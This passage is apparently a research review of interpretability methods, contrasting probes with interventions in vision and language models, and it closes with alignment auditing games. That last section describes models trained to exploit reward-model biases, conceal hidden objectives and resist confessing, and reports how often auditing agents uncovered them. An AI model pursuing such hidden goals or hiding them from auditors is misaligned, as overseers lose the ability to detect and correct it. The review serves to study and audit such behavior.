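Islam and colleagues conclude that the stylized-picture network relies more on its shape units. They point out that increasing the number of removed shape units from 100 to 300 lowered its score by 11.3 points, compared with 8.4 for the ImageNet network. But removing texture units over the same range lowered its score by the same 11.3 points. Removing 300 units of either kind hurt it badly, and the kind of unit made a difference of only two to four points. For silhouettes, removing texture units instead did more harm, with a score of 55.0 after 300 were removed, compared with 58.6 after 300 shape units were removed. The comparison between the two networks is also doubtful, because their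 starting scores appear to come from read-out modules of different depths.

In another version, they kept only the top shape or texture units and trained new read-outs on them. As they had predicted, the ImageNet network did better with its texture units and the stylized-picture network with its shape units. But a new read-out can learn to use whatever remains, so this is closer to probing than to testing what the network itself uses. They didn't measure the networks' own labels in either experiment, so the results don't show whether the networks' classifications depend on these units.

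Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did measure the network's own performance. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units, and scored each one by

selectivity = (*μ*(max) − *μ*(rest)) / (*μ*(max) + *μ*(rest)),

where *μ*(max) is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and *μ*(rest) is its average for all the others. A unit that is active only for ships scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for everything scores 0. They then ablated the units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose.

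Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones. In a ResNet-50, selective filters were also no more important than the others. So a unit that responds only to dogs isn't necessarily the part of the network that recognizes dogs. The result has less bearing on curve detectors, because Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves.

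Bau and colleagues found units whose removal greatly affected the performance of a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They first compared where each unit was most active with a map of the objects in the picture. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, although the training labels named only scenes. They then removed some of that layer's 512 units and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from everything else, a test on which guessing would score 50 percent.

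| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other scenes followed the same pattern, and removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0 percent. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and tested them on different ones, so the drops are not just a result of picking units that happened to matter for the training pictures.

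These findings conflict less with those of Morcos et al. than they seem to. Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but lowered accuracy over all scenes by only 0.7 points. Morcos and colleagues measured error over all classes together, so a unit that was vital for one class could have looked unimportant. This explanation works better for their ImageNet network than for their networks with ten classes, where losing a whole class should noticeably raise the overall error. The studies also chose units differently. Bau and colleagues first found the units whose removal did the most damage and then looked at what those units responded to, whereas a search that starts from selective units will also find many that later layers do not use.

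### Grammar that a model encodes but may not use

Language researchers had a similar problem, because probes kept finding grammatical information in models without showing whether the models used it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. A probe then tried to read the tense of new sentences from the network's activations. It was right 82.8 percent of the time for a network trained on the past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent for one trained on the same number of mixed pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

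Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two figures were 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance. The control was slightly imperfect because the automatic tense labels matched the standard ones only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got in. The larger limit is that Ravichander and colleagues didn't alter tense inside the network. They showed that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require, but the network might still have been using that property.

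Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made the alteration. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and removed one grammatical property at a time in these steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's last layer.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
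4. Pass the altered activations to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information didn't reduce word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0 percent before and 94.2 percent after. Removing detailed parts of speech, such as "plural noun", cut accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while removing random directions cut it to 56.5 percent. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish much about the correlation, but the phrase result clearly shows that a probe can decode information the word-prediction layer didn't need.

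That result applies to the last layer and to sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the random control. BERT may also have used the information in earlier layers.

The large drops are hard to interpret because the repeated probes removed so much of BERT's activations. Out of 768 dimensions, they removed 585 directions for detailed parts of speech and 738 for grammatical relations such as "subject". Removing that many would lower accuracy on almost any task. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the method with gentler ones. One of these, mean projection, removes the direction between the average activation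 for words with a given label and the average for all other words, so it needs one direction per label. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1 percent before.

| Property removed | Repeated probes | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
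| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property with repeated probes, so the large drops in those cases are not evidence that BERT used the property. With mean projection, removing any of the properties did more harm than the random control. LEACE, a related method that provably removes every linear trace of the property, gave somewhat smaller losses. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but the loss from removing the detailed parts of speech is about 23 to 29 points rather than 82. The finding about phrases probably holds, because Elazar and colleagues removed only 22 to 36 directions for it.

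Removing a property can also remove whatever is correlated with it. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which a probe could be detecting when it appears to detect parts of speech. One check is to supply the correct labels, retrain the prediction layer and see whether accuracy recovers. After mean projection, it recovered to about 97 percent for all three properties. That is higher than the original 94 percent, so the retraining and the correct labels must have done more than restore what was removed. A full recovery therefore doesn't prove that only the intended property was removed.

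### Truth probes and the features behind them

Researchers have recently asked the same question about properties that matter for safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to give wrong "True" or "False" answers to factual questions. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked these features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly a small change in it would shift the relative likelihood of the two answers. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

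Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed 6 percent, and ablating random features changed 1 percent. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation hadn't simply broken it. When the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent.

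The result follows partly from how the second list was chosen, because it consists of features that the output is sensitive to. The probe's list also ignored how active each feature was, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. Subtracting features chosen using both the probe and their activity changed 17.6 percent of the answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 features closest to the probe's direction. So a probe can help locate what a model uses, but its weights alone don't identify it well.

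The gap between what can be decoded and what affects the output also varies between models and layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's parent category was decodable in four models. It found that the directions involved influenced the predicted words fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B was perfect at all 32 layers, so its scores did not indicate that intervening along a related direction would have its largest effect at layer 5.

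### Bias in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used an intervention to address hiring bias. They gave language models job applications that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction to avoid bias was enough. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, favoring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, and models could infer demographic information from details as slight as a candidate's college.

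Karvonen and Marks then searched the models whose internals they could access for directions that correlated with race and gender in a simple artificial dataset. During each decision, they replaced the activity along those directions with a fixed value, so it no longer varied with the candidate. This usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1 percent, and always to below 2.5 percent, with little change in the models' general performance.

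Comparing the models' choices had already exposed the bias, so detecting it didn't require looking inside them. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed it. The intervention added evidence that the bias depended on information along those directions, and it gave a way to reduce the bias where instructions had failed.

### A probe that finds nothing

A failed probe is also easy to misread. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave puzzles to the language model Gemma-4-31B-it. Each puzzle had two opening moves, A and B, and each move led through a series of states to a reward. The model had to name the better move, and it chose correctly in all 60 short puzzles and 48 of 60 longer ones. Sion wanted to know whether the activations just before the answer also contained the path the model rejected.

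A probe was used to predict the second state on that path from six candidates. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right in both versions of a paired puzzle, which would happen by guessing about 2.8 percent of the time. The probe was correct 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a simple baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice.

The probe's failure doesn't show that the model fails to represent the path it rejects, because the same kind of probe also couldn't reliably identify states that were printed in the prompt and lay on the chosen path. It represented each candidate by the fixed vectors for the letters in its label, which evidently wasn't enough. When Sion instead represented the candidates by the model's activations while reading them, the score rose to about 69 percent. That score isn't good evidence that the model represents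 the rejected path either. There were only two states at that depth, so a decoder could find the one on the chosen path and pick the other, and this shortcut scored 82 percent.

Sion then redesigned the puzzles so that both possible answers lay on the rejected path. The probe first had to find information that should be there. It identified a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6 percent of the time, and how that path continued 75.6 percent of the time. It identified how the rejected path continued 52.1 percent of the time, and the difference from the 50 percent expected from guessing could be due to chance.

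This second failure is better evidence than the first that the information is absent, because the probe worked on similar content. The information could still be at another position or in a form that this probe can't read. Or the model might compare the paths while reading the prompt and keep only the outcome. In the earlier puzzles, simple probes could read the model's choice almost perfectly and the difference in reward with about 93 percent accuracy.

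### How interventions mislead

A small effect after ablation may mean that other components took over. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. When researchers ablate some heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. To check for this, a researcher can record the later components during the ablation, then repeat it while holding them at their normal values. If the effect is much larger the second time, compensation was hiding it. A cruder version of this test is to ablate the suspected backups together with the original part.

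Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which silencing a region makes it look more necessary than it is. In research on zebra finches, silencing one brain region stops a bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts downstream circuits.

Something similar can happen in a network when an intervention creates activity that no real input would produce. Later layers may then fail because the activity is unfamiliar, much as image classifiers fail on strange pictures. The replacement value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. A unit that is usually silent and occasionally very active may almost never be at its average, which could explain the difference.

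The best way to check for general damage is to try several replacement values, including ones from other real inputs, and to compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. Reporting the size of the change also helps. In the truth-probe study, ablating the shared features removed 5.7 percent of the size of the activations, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the changed answers.

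Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a subtler error in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*: patching a direction can change the output through a path that is normally dormant. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. For an input *x*, let the units be (*x*, 0, *x*), and let

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit).

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third. With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

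Now suppose a researcher patches the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The runs differ by 2 in the first unit and not at all in the second, so the patch raises both units by 1 and gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the researcher had replaced the whole input. The direction seems to carry the input to the output, but the third unit, which normally does this, hasn't changed.

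Patching each unit separately reveals the mistake. Copying only the first unit gives (3, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Copying only the second changes nothing, because both values are zero. Copying only the third gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3. In a real network, a researcher can remove the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers and test whether the effect remains. The researcher can also check whether the path that produced the effect is ever active on ordinary inputs.

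Even an intervention without these faults may not show what the altered part computes. Removing the "snow" unit makes a network worse at recognizing ski resorts, but the same drop in accuracy would occur if the unit responded to smooth white surfaces in general. In one test in the truth-probe study, removing features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. The features evidently influenced which word the model chose, but removing them didn't make it honest.

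Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part supposedly performs, then working out what else should change and what should stay the same. Huang and Chang's counting model shows why this is useful. Copying one object's middle-layer activations from a two-object picture into a one-object picture could change the model's answer from one to two. If those activations carried the total, copying them from a three-object picture should change the answer to three, and copying them from a four-object picture should change it to four. The answer was two in both cases, so the activations contain something that raises the count, but apparently not the total itself.

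## Why the results can differ without contradicting each other

A network can store shape perfectly, go by texture when the two conflict, and still classify many images correctly when texture is removed. A toy model small enough to check by hand shows how this is possible.

### A toy model with two cues

Every picture in this toy world shows either a cat (+1) or an elephant (−1). The model extracts two numbers from it, *s* for shape and *t* for texture. Each is +1 if that cue indicates a cat and −1 if it indicates an elephant, and the model stores both without error. It then computes

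*y* = *s* + 3*t* + *ε*

and answers "cat" if *y* is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. The noise *ε* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It stands for everything else in a picture that might sway the answer. By construction, texture counts three times as much as shape.

If the cues push toward an answer with total strength *m*, the model gives that answer with probability Φ(*m*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Removing a cue means setting its number to zero.

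| Test | Strength *m* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for either cue | | 100% correct for both |
| Cues agree | 1 + 3 = 4 | 97.7% correct |
| Texture removed | 1 | 69.1% correct |
| Shape removed | 3 | 93.3% correct |
| Cues conflict | 1 − 3 = −2 | follows shape 15.9% of the time |

Different tests of the model would give different results, all of them correct. A probe would show that the model has perfect information about shape. A cue-conflict test would show a shape bias of 16 percent, lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's. With texture removed, the model keeps 71 percent of its accuracy, but this figure overstates how well it does, since guessing gets half the pictures right. Removing either cue lowers accuracy, so the model uses both.

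No single percentage is enough to infer the 3-to-1 weighting. With the weights unchanged, shape wins about 3 in 100,000 conflicts if the noise is lowered to a standard deviation of 0.5, and 42 percent of conflicts if it is raised to 10. Shape bias therefore depends on both the weight of each cue and how noisy the decision is.

### How unequal damage changes the verdict

The table assumes that an experimenter can remove one cue completely without affecting the other, but real operations are not that precise. Suppose a mild blur removes 20 percent of the texture and none of the shape, while a shuffle removes all of the shape and half of the texture. The next table shows the results for the original model and for a second model with the weights swapped, so that shape counts three times as much as texture.

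| Operation | Texture-driven model (*s* + 3*t*) | Shape-driven model (3*s* + *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Mild blur | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Shuffle | 77.3% | 59.9% |

The shuffle meant to remove shape took away 2.5 units of signal, 1.5 of which were texture. The texture-driven model loses about 20 points under the shuffle and about 2 under the operation meant to remove texture, so it looks as if it relies on shape. Both models do worse under the shuffle, so knowing which operation hurts a model more cannot distinguish a texture-driven model from a shape-driven one.

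In general, if an operation leaves a fraction *a* of the shape signal and *b* of the texture signal, the model loses

(1 − *a*)*w*ₛ + (1 − *b*)*w*ₜ,

where *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the weights it gives to shape and texture. A drop in accuracy reflects only this total. To work back to the weights, an experimenter needs to know *a* and *b* from somewhere else. If each operation removed exactly half of its own cue and none of the other, the texture-driven model would score 89.4 percent with half its texture and 96.0 percent with half its shape, which is the right order.

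The same problem could explain the suppression dispute. Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs depend more on shape, while Jiang and colleagues, using different operations, found that they depend more on texture. Unequal damage could produce either result. If a gentle distortion leaves 80 percent of the shape, and a harsh filter removes all the texture along with half the shape, the shape-driven model scores 95.5 percent after the distortion and 77.3 percent after the filter, which makes it look texture-driven.

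The toy model doesn't settle who is right, because nobody knows *a* and *b* for a real shuffle or a real blur. Jiang and colleagues devised an index to try to estimate the damage, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that either operation isolates its cue. Real networks may also recognize an object from either cue alone instead of adding the two, and unfamiliar pictures can cause errors.

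### Three things called shape

The toy model has a single number for shape, whereas researchers have used the word for at least three things:

- the silhouette, meaning the region the object covers and its outer boundary
- contour fragments and parts, such as a curve, the point of an ear or a wheel
- the global arrangement, meaning how the parts fit together

Nicholas Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate the influence of shape from that of texture. They used 40 silhouettes filled with the surface texture of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. The network VGG-19 gave the texture's category a higher probability than the shape's for 23 of the 40. The shape's category had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 artifacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. They suggest several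 explanations, including that artifacts have more distinctive local contours and that animals' outlines change with pose.

Baker and colleagues then removed the competing surface textures. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the correct label first for any of 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of them, perhaps because an envelope is also white with thin black lines. The networks recognized some solid silhouettes, however. In the last experiment, the researchers disrupted the global shape and kept the local features. Human accuracy fell to 28 percent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers changed the contours locally instead, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects.

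*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments for neural networks, includes a later version of this test that uses silhouettes from nine ImageNet categories. In the "Frankenstein" version, the top half of each object is mirrored and realigned with the bottom half so that the figure stays in one piece. People did much worse on these figures than on unaltered ones, while networks did about equally well on both. Each half keeps its own internal arrangement, so the result shows only that the networks did not rely on how the halves fit together. They may still have used the arrangement within each half.

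Sorted by what they tested, the main findings look much less contradictory:

| Study | Test | Kind of shape | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Read the object's outline from the activations | Silhouette | Mostly recoverable |
| Olah and colleagues | Study single neurons | Contour fragments | Curve detectors exist |
| Burgert and colleagues | 6 by 6 shuffle | Fragments and arrangement | ResNet-50 keeps 28% of its accuracy |
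| Burgert and colleagues | 3 by 3 shuffle | Mainly arrangement | ResNet-50 keeps 83% |
| Baker and colleagues (2018) | Disrupt global shape, keep local features | Arrangement | Labels stay the same |
| Doshi and colleagues | Same patches in two arrangements | Arrangement | Higher shape bias often brings little improvement |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape against texture | All three together | Texture usually wins |

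Like Baker and colleagues, Burgert and colleagues found that networks depend heavily on local contours and much less on the overall arrangement, although the title of their paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, sounds like a rebuttal of Baker and colleagues. These findings are also compatible with an older positive result. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to tiny differences in shape and can account for many human judgments of shape. Baker and colleagues object that such tests had not distinguished local features from global ones. If so, the tests are good evidence that networks register contours, but not that they use the overall arrangement.

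Evidence for one kind of shape doesn't carry over to another because a network can have any of them without the rest. If a network that detects only fur is shown a picture of a dog, its activations mark where the fur is, and the edge of that region is the dog's silhouette. A read-out module could therefore recover the outline almost perfectly, even though the network has never used an outline. Similarly, two dots above a short line have the arrangement of a face without its contours, and a drawer full of loose bicycle parts has the right fragments but neither the silhouette nor the arrangement of a bicycle.

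According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a BagNet resembles several standard CNNs, including VGG-16 and ResNet-152, in its errors, in the features it is sensitive to and in how parts of an image interact. The review describes a BagNet as unable to encode shape at all, but this is true only of the global arrangement of parts, because the small patches it uses can still contain local contours. The resemblance is therefore evidence against the standard CNNs relying on global arrangement, but not against their relying on local contours.

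### Large representations and important ones

The feature that takes up most of a network's activity need not matter most for the output, even though it is usually what someone looking inside notices. A small change to the toy model shows why. Suppose the model stores shape as 10*s* and texture as *t*, and the last step multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 3. The output is the same as before, so texture still wins 84 percent of conflicts. But if the two cues vary independently, shape now accounts for 100/101, or 99 percent, of the variance in the activations.

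Something similar happens in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists. The researchers then measured how much of the activity just before the output each feature explained:

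*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ‖² / Σ‖*h*ᵢ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for input *i*, after subtracting the average over all inputs, and *ĥ*ᵢ is the best linear prediction of it from the feature alone. The easy feature explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent.

Both features still controlled their outputs. The researchers took the difference between the activations with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped every answer about the chosen feature and none about the other, except when the change for the hard feature was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as one would expect if it takes up less of the activity.

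Part of the imbalance comes from learning order, since networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, each producing different internal activity, so the activity related to it is more spread out. The imbalance also depended on how common each feature was in the training data, even when the network's outputs were equally accurate for rare and common features.

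Whether shape or texture took up more of a network's activity depended on the architecture. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name the color, texture and shape of a single object. Color took up the most activity in plain CNNs, while shape took up the most in ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry activations past some layers. Shape was still the slowest feature for the ResNets to learn. When the pictures contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, color and texture took up more activity than shape in both kinds of network. So a layer dominated by shape may reflect the architecture and training task more than any preference for shape in the network's answers.

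Decodability can mislead in a similar way. Hermann and Lampinen gave networks an easy cue and a hard cue to the same label. The networks relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80 percent of the time and the hard cue was right 90 percent of the time. A probe could read the easy cue fairly well even when that cue was useless for the task, but it could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. A high probe score would therefore be weak evidence that a network uses an easy feature, but much better evidence that it uses a hard one.

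In the extreme case, a computation can depend on information that is unreadable at every step. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, cite homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it, yet the final answer is correct. This is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that the pressure to compute efficiently may be one reason networks tend toward more readable formats. The example still shows that a system can use information even if no probe can find it.

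Intervention studies only partly solve this problem, because researchers mostly intervene on features they have already found. If their search favors large features, they can prove that each one matters and still miss a small one that matters as much. Sparse autoencoders may favor large features because they are trained to minimize squared error when reproducing the activations, and leaving out a small feature adds little error. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute, making that feature look like the only cause.

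The size of a representation is still informative. The easy feature in these experiments had a large representation, and it did control its output. The researchers also trained new classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a new label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied more on the easier one. A large representation may therefore be better evidence of what later training will pick up than of what the network relies on now.

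### Information for an observer and information for the system

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, with brain scans rather than model activations. In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain that decoding some content from a brain region shows that the information is present there. Calling the region a *representation* of that content also claims that the signal's function is to inform the regions that receive it, which requires separate evidence.

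*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018) gives the example of a decoder trained on the retina's responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. The decoder can tell the two pictures apart because they produce different activity in the retina, even though the retina does not sort animals into species. A decoder would suggest that a brain region separates the two categories only if it also worked on new cats and dogs.

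The paper also explains why a decoder's weights are hard to interpret. Suppose one measurement contains the signal plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a measurement with no information about the signal. This may partly explain why the features closest to a probe's direction can be poor guides to what a language model uses.

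Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate four questions about a neural response. Their example is a person deciding whether to eat an apple, and a response that might represent its ripeness. The response is *sensitive* if ripeness can be inferred from it, *specific* if little besides ripeness changes it, *invariant* if it does not depend on other features, such as color, once ripeness is fixed, and *functional* if later processes use it. They define the first two as

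sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*) and specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*),

where *H* is the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits, and *I* is how much knowing the response *r* reduces the uncertainty about the feature *s*. If shape and texture are independent coin flips, the toy model's stored activity has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of ½ for each of them. The scores are identical for the two cues, although one counts three times as much, because neither formula mentions the output.

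A signal is functional only if it helps cause behavior, so correlation with behavior is not enough to establish functionality. Pohl and colleagues imagine a brain area that receives some spillover from the ripeness signal but plays no part in the decision. Its activity would carry information about the apple and even predict whether the person eats it. Something similar seems to happen in human vision. Hu and colleagues cite work in which an object's category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it.

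If what counts is whether a system uses a state, then "use" needs a definition too. *Use and usability*, by Ben Baker and colleagues, describes two common ones. Under the first, a state is used if it affects outward behavior. Under the second, it is used if it affects some other part of the system. A phone number held in memory but never dialed is used only in the second sense.

The toy model has the same ambiguity. Without noise, *y* = *s* + 3*t*, so whenever texture is present, the answer matches texture and removing shape never changes it. Removing shape does change the score *y*, which falls from 4 to 3 when both cues indicate a cat. If texture is missing, shape decides every answer. Whether this model uses shape therefore depends on whether the question is about its answers or its scores, and on which pictures it covers.

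Even clear evidence that an internal state has a causal effect does not establish what that state represents, as with the "snow" unit in the scene network. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey. According to Ben Baker and colleagues, researchers still debate what that activity represents and in what format.

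### What a real contradiction would look like

Two findings contradict each other when they make opposite predictions about the same output on the same inputs. Suppose a researcher studied the toy model's internals and reported that it computes 3*s* + *t* plus the same noise. That account predicts that shape will win 84.1 percent of conflicts, but the test would show 15.9 percent. The internal account would be wrong, and distinguishing preference from reliance or giving "shape" a second meaning would not change that.

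Little of the dispute about image networks involves contradictory results. Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. would presumably agree on what a given ResNet-50 scores on a given set of shuffled pictures. They disagree about how much of the drop in accuracy to blame on lost shape. They would contradict each other only if they made conflicting predictions about the network's accuracy on newly altered pictures before anyone tested it.

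The results come closest to conflicting over whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2018 that networks have "no access to global object shapes", while Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a dog's head and neck only when the head is on the correct side. But they studied different networks, and Baker and colleagues looked at final labels while Olah and colleagues looked at neuron activations. Baker and colleagues also warn that a network may contain shape information that is overshadowed by other cues, so a test of the labels can miss it. They call this the latency problem. Labels alone therefore can't support their conclusion that networks have no access to global shape.

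A single experiment could test whether the two findings conflict. A researcher could edit photographs of dogs in profile, moving each head to the wrong end of the body, and record InceptionV1's probability for the correct breed. If the network ignores arrangement, the probability should hardly change. If the head-and-neck neurons matter for the label, the probability should fall, but fall less when the researcher holds those neurons at their values from the unaltered photograph. The researcher would also need pictures with the head cut out and pasted back in the right place, to rule out the effect of the cut itself.

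Internal and behavioral evidence can also conflict about a single cue. Suppose that replacing a "texture direction" inside a network changes its label on 200 photographs, but repainting the texture in those photographs to match the replacement does not. Both changes are supposed to alter the cue in the same way, so at least one description must be wrong. The direction might carry something besides texture, the replacement might have worked through a normally dormant path, or the repainting might have left enough of the old texture for the network to recognize. A good first step would be to measure the direction's activity on the repainted photographs. If the activity has barely changed, the repainting did not change what the direction carries.

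## Audits of language models with a known hidden flaw

When two methods disagree about what a ResNet-50 relies on, there is no known answer to check them against. With language models, researchers can create a known answer by training a model to have a particular hidden habit or goal. They then challenge people or programs that don't know the secret to find it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism and the challenge an auditing game. Because the organizers know the right answer, they can score both internal and behavioral methods by how often each one leads an auditor to it.

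### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, and not to reveal this objective. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and their grades have biases that the language model can exploit. According to Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, the model exploited even biases that its training had not covered, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit particular biases.

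*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four results are too few to show how much internal features helped compared with training data or conversation, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* got around this by replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity.

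A single agent won 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 percent. Anthropic reports that the internal tools and the training-data search were both key to winning, so talking to the model was evidently not enough for most of these agents. One agent used an internal tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. The 42 percent figure is probably inflated, because Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game. Also, few outside auditors would be able to search the training data.

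### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Auditing one model with one objective is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one version invents citations about AI safety, another leans toward Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behavior in two ways, using either example conversations that show it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Combining these with two kinds of concealment training gave four versions of each behavior, or 56 models in all.

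In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests without concealment training, models trained on documents revealed their hidden behavior on about 51 percent of prompts, and models trained on conversations did so on about 9 percent. The stronger concealment training, which also penalized confessions, cut these rates to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It submitted up to ten guesses about the flaw and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times in each set-up, for more than 11,000 audits in total. The table shows some of the results.

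| Extra tool | Audits won |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how replies begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioral test | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

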